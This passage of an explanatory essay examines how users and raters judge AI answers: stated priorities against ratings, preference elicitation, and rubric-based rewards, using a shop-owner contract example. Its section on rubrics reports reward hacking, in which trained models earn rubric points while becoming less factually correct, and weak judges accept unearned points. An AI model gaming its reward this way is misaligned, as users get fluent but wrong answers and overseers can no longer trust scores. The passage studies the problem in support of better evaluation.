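There is less evidence on how experts and lay people differ in judging AI output than in judging interpreting, and much of it concerns fiction. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) works out which story features best predict each reader's preferences, then sorts readers by taste into two groups. Most general readers fell into one group and most literary critics and other experts into the other, with literature students spread across both. However, the readers' judgements came from five separate datasets, so the groups may have differed partly because they had read different stories.

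In interpreting, professionals and audiences ranked the criteria in nearly the same order, perhaps because they agree on what an interpretation is for, while a story can please in many ways. For factual answers, it would be more useful to compare, for example, how doctors and patients rate the same medical advice. Doctors would notice a wrong dose, and the difference between their ratings and the patients' would show how much the patients had been unable to check.

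Trained raters don't always agree with one another. Fantinuoli and Prandi's six raters disagreed so much about how intelligible the human interpreters were that their scores fell well short of the usual standard for reliability, though they agreed more about the machine.

### How far the comparison with interpreting goes

Users of both interpreters and assistants may take a confident manner as a sign of accuracy. This sign is less reliable with an assistant, which can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the raters in PRISM had even less reason than Garzone's engineers to treat polish as evidence of accuracy.

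Readers can reread an AI's answer, look things up, ask a follow-up question or point to a passage they dislike. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers highlighted good and poor passages in human and machine translations. In 691 of 755 judgements, they preferred the version with the better balance of good to poor highlights. They may have highlighted passages to justify a preference they already had, but a delegate listening to an interpreter has no transcript to highlight.

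These advantages matter only if people use them, and people may not think much about checking. When Lai and colleagues asked people why they wanted AI help with a particular email, only 1.3% of the reasons they gave were about the result being easy to verify.

Users of a spoken assistant lose some of these advantages and again hear a voice. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people rated PRISM answers both as text and as synthetic speech. The paper cautions that models had written those answers for reading, and that speech written for listening may differ.

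The raters whose choices train an assistant usually see two or more answers together, a comparison delegates almost never get to make. This could help raters notice errors. If one answer gives a dose of 15 milligrams and the other 50, at least one must be wrong, even if the rater doesn't know which. But it also draws attention to differences in style, just as hearing the lively version first made the flat one seem worse to Collados Aís's listeners. If both answers contain the same mistake, or the rater doesn't look up the dose, style may be the only difference she can judge.

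## Writing a preference specification for an AI assistant

A shop owner has told the developer of her voice assistant that accuracy matters far more to her than style. But when she asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's contract, she rates a fluent summary with the wrong notice period higher than a halting one with the right period. To write down what she wants from the assistant, the developer has to decide whether to believe her stated priority or her ratings.

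### Whether statements or ratings should prevail

The argument for ratings is that the user heard both summaries and liked one better. A developer who overrules her because she ought to care about notice periods is being paternalistic. Ratings also pick up wishes that surveys leave out, such as length. And people can describe their wishes wrongly even when they can see everything they are judging. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The participant had probably not thought of universities, so the later judgement is the better guide.

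The argument for using stated priorities is that the shop owner couldn't hear the mistake, so a developer who trains on her ratings will reward similar mistakes. But a developer shouldn't take every stated priority at face value, because people may give the answer that sounds respectable, and Diriker's listeners meant many different things by "accuracy".

A developer who overrules someone's taste is fairly accused of paternalism. If the shop owner likes a warm voice, nobody else can tell her she doesn't. But telling her that the notice period is 90 days, not 30, corrects a factual error, and she would presumably want to know. If she still prefers the fluent summary after learning of the mistake, the developer has little reason to overrule her, at least where the mistake affects nobody else.

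So the specification should follow her ratings for properties she can perceive, such as tone and length. It should follow her stated priority for accuracy, and someone or something else should measure whether the answers are accurate.

### Asking people what they want

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to learn users' preferences. Participants in the PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues also favoured methods that ask people for their preferences over methods that infer them from demographics or past chats.

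Some evidence suggests that the answers are useful. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers how important eight criteria were, such as originality and clarity, before they rated research ideas. The sum of each researcher's criterion scores, weighted by their stated priorities, strongly predicted their overall rating. This is weaker support than it seems, because someone who likes an idea tends to score it highly on everything, so equal weights might have predicted the ratings nearly as well.

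A model can also interview the user. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for five minutes, using borderline examples, yes-or-no questions or open questions. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict how each person would judge new cases. The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal bread, and which email addresses are valid. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs on all three topics, although the differences weren't always statistically significant. For email addresses, the paragraphs led to slightly worse predictions than no information at all. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

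Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, added a step that encourages reflection. After a person commented on several examples, a model suggested what she might be basing her judgements on and what else she could consider. She then said which of these mattered to her and judged the example the model was least certain about. Of the 30 participants, 21 judged whether a character in an apple-picking game behaved respectfully, and nine judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Their later judgements were 9 to 12% easier to predict than with a similar method without the reflection step. All the participants came from one university, so this is only early evidence.

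Interviews can make a vague wish more specific, but they can't reveal a mistake the user doesn't know about. The shop owner won't complain about the notice period, however good the questions are.

### Working out weights from choices

Market researchers estimate weights with conjoint analysis, which Green and Rao introduced to marketing (*Your Reviews Replicate You*, 2026). People judge products that differ in several attributes at once, such as phones with different prices, sizes and batteries. The researcher then calculates how much each attribute affected their judgements. The interpreting experiment proposed earlier, which would vary accuracy, fluency and intonation separately, would work the same way.

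Five properties with three levels each make 243 versions, and people's answers become less reliable as a survey goes on. Researchers can instead show a balanced selection of versions, if they assume that most properties don't affect one another's weight. A model can easily produce versions of an AI answer, for example by rewriting it in another tone, but someone has to check that the facts haven't changed.

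Researchers can also estimate weights from ordinary choices if they measure the properties of each answer. *MedArena* (2026) did this with clinicians' choices, separating the effects of length, headers, lists, bold text and citations from the quality of the models. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They measured thirteen features of style and had an AI model score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. This is how often a typical user would choose the better or longer answer if the two were otherwise alike:

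| Difference between the answers | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Includes a table | 54% |

Serious mistakes therefore lowered an answer's rating more than extra length raised it, as the stated-priority view predicts. But extra length raised ratings slightly more than improving a somewhat flawed answer to a perfect one did. The checking view can explain this, because small mistakes are harder to notice, but they may also matter less to people.

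Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, but a developer shouldn't conclude that one user in six is happy with false information. Some of these users may care about accuracy but be unable to judge it, and the AI model that scored the answers will sometimes have been wrong. The estimate also depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers.

Another method turns people's choices into written principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a model reads pairs of answers and suggests principles that could explain why people chose one over the other. Software groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each remaining principle accounts for the choices. The ones that do well form the final list.

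*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that such lists correctly predicted about 65% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also compared two ways of applying the same lists. In one, a model read the whole list and chose an answer, and in the other, each principle counted as one vote. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. A list that contains "be correct" and "be brief", for example, doesn't settle what to do when the correct answer is long. Better-written principles raised agreement to 78%.

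A more basic problem with this method is that if the shop owner keeps choosing fluent summaries with mistakes in them, it will infer that she wants fluent summaries, because her choices don't show that she thought those summaries were right.

### Criteria that change during grading

People often don't know all their criteria until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Participants graded its outputs with a thumbs up or down, and several wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Some also changed what a criterion meant. For example, two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the names were.

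People need criteria to grade, but they discover their criteria by grading. One participant thought the software should make everybody look at 20 examples first. Participants also found some criteria hard to judge themselves, such as word count, which a program should check instead.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes similar changes among people using a scoring tool called Attune. One participant added the patient's age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. Another added a criterion for grammatical errors after reading some student essays. Both studies were small, and participants in the Attune study made only a few such additions.

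A revised criterion isn't always a better one. The two people who settled for mostly proper nouns may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. A developer should therefore record why a criterion changed. The person may have learned something about the task, such as that blood loss is worse in children, or may have given up on correct dates only because the assistant kept getting them wrong.

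The weights people give to criteria may be more stable than the criteria themselves. Zhang and colleagues had the researchers in their study rate ideas again, typically about three weeks later, and found no significant change in how much each of the eight criteria counted. But individual ratings varied so much that when a person rated the same idea twice, a difference of less than about 4.4 points out of 10 could have been noise.

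They had also used the first ratings to tune a system that selected AI-generated ideas. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but an idea that hadn't changed rose by 0.44 points over the same period, so there was no sign that tuning had helped. Both rises were small enough to be due to chance. Including the same answer in every round of ratings is an easy way to avoid mistaking a change in the raters for an improvement in the assistant.

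### Rubrics as rewards

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers turned written criteria into rubrics, or checklists for scoring answers, and trained models on the scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the method:

1. A model reads a question and a good reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question.
2. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
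3. A judge model decides whether each new answer meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight.
5. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

In a variant that did slightly better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. A model trained this way scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a test that uses doctors' criteria to score medical conversations, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on a judge's marks without a rubric. Rubrics with the same general criteria for every question, such as "response is concise", worked less well.

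A rubric lets a developer give accuracy the weight that users say it deserves, but an inaccurate answer can still make up the lost points on other criteria. For example, a medical question might have one essential criterion, the right dose, with a weight of 1, three important criteria weighted 0.7 each, and two optional ones weighted 0.3 each. An answer that gets only the dose wrong scores 2.7 out of 3.7, or 73%. An answer with the right dose that misses two important criteria scores 62%. The dangerous answer scores higher, even though the dose has more weight than any other criterion. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any answer with the wrong dose.

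Training a model on a rubric can also worsen qualities the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics and had three stronger models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

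The make-up of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or avoiding a fault. A model can earn points for listing side effects without getting them right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical consultations, where coverage rose by 5 points and appropriateness fell by 28. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that the total score can rise while some qualities get worse, even qualities that are in the rubric. AI models judged the answers in the first two of these studies, so those results don't show which answers patients or doctors would prefer.

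The quality of the judge matters too. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical tasks with a weak judge, the share of newly earned points that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this problem by having a stronger model score the same answers every 20 training steps and measuring the gap between the two scores.

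Judges can also be too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback that other models had written on faulty programs. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Newer models may well do better, but running the code or looking up the figure, where a developer can, is safer than relying on a judge's opinion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which two kinds of reward, automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, did better together than either did alone.

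### A procedure

The evidence suggests six steps for writing a specification. Some rest on experiments, while others are inferences from the work on interpreting and AI answers:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the user for her priorities in concrete terms, and again after she has seen some answers | Experiments by Li and colleagues on questioning, and small studies such as that of Shankar and colleagues on changing criteria |
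| 2. Show her answers in which accuracy and delivery vary separately | Standard practice in market research, but an inference for this purpose |
| 3. Estimate her effective weights | Fradkin and colleagues did this for a large population, but estimates for one person are imprecise |
| 4. Show her any conflict between those weights and her priorities | Mostly inference, though Blair and colleagues tested a related step |
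| 5. Verify accuracy by some means other than her rating | Experiments show that listeners miss errors, but the best check depends on the subject |
| 6. Record her wishes about delivery separately | Mostly inference, with some support from simulations |

The simulations in the last row come from Fradkin and colleagues, who summarized the tastes of each of 100 simulated users in at most four plain instructions, such as to be concise or to use tables. Their formula predicts that users would prefer an answer written with their own instructions 68% of the time, but no real person rated these answers. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the formula gives a link the same value whether or not it works. Someone who asks for links presumably wants working ones, so even a preference about presentation may require checking the answer for accuracy.

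The formula from the discussion of the checking view shows how the procedure could work for the shop owner. Like the listener in that discussion, she gives accuracy 80% of the weight and can at first check only a quarter of it. She rates four summaries of the contract that differ in real accuracy and delivery. The developer then puts the relevant contract clause next to each claim, which lets her check 90% of the accuracy, and she rates the summaries again.

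| Summary | Accuracy | Delivery | Her rating when she can check 25% | Her rating when she can check 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fluent | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Accurate but halting | 9 | 4 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Faulty but fluent | 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Faulty and halting | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

In her first ratings, losing four points of accuracy lowers a summary's rating by only 0.8 points, so accuracy has an effective weight of 0.2, well below the 0.8 she stated. Once she can see the clauses, the same loss lowers the rating by 2.9 points, and the effective weight rises to 0.72. She now prefers the accurate, halting summary by 7.6 to 6.1, although her priorities haven't changed.

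If her ratings had stayed the same after she saw the mistakes, the delivery view would be right about her. The developer could then show her both sets of numbers and ask which she wants the assistant to follow.

If she rates accuracy separately, her first ratings are enough to calculate her sincere weight, before she checks anything more. The four lost points lower her first accuracy rating by one point and her overall rating by 0.8, and dividing 0.8 by 1 gives a weight of 0.8. With real ratings this would be unreliable, because random variation could easily be larger than either change. Showing her the clauses makes the differences bigger and easier to measure.

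Her specification might require every date and sum to match the contract, with a program or a lawyer checking each one. A separate part would require a fluent voice and short sentences. The assistant would have to satisfy both parts, so a pleasant delivery couldn't make up for a wrong date.

The 90% in this example is an assumption and is probably too high. Gile's participants disagreed about errors even when they had both transcripts, and a shop owner may misread a legal clause. If the true figure is below the roughly 70% worked out earlier, she would still prefer the faulty summary.

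### What the procedure costs

Estimating a user's weights takes a lot of that user's time. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, ten comparisons captured 29% of the extra benefit of knowing a user's tastes, and 40 captured 58%. Those simulations began with good estimates for the whole population and assumed that each user's tastes stay the same. Few people will make 40 comparisons before using an assistant. A developer could estimate typical weights from a paid group, then ask each new user only about the wishes people differ on most. For instance, Fradkin and colleagues found that 42% of users would prefer an answer without a table.

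Expert checking costs money, though experts may not have to write the rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics from reference answers, the assistant trained with them scored 35.9% on HealthBench, about the same as the 34.8% with rubrics written by people. Without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. Somebody still has to supply the knowledge, but an expert's time may be better spent on good example answers than on long checklists.

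Partly correct answers are especially hard to check. Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI model rescore a sample for accuracy, and the two models' scores fell in the same category (low, middle or high) for 81% of answers. But the second model gave a middle score to only 46% of the answers that the first had scored in the middle. Experts would therefore be most useful on partly correct answers, where automatic scores differ most.

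For some requests, nobody can verify the answer when the user rates it. If a shop owner asks whether to open a second branch, even an expert can't know which advice will turn out best. A specification can still require the assistant to use correct figures, reason soundly and say honestly how uncertain its advice is. The owner's rating shows whether she found the advice useful, but the developer shouldn't record it as a score for accuracy.
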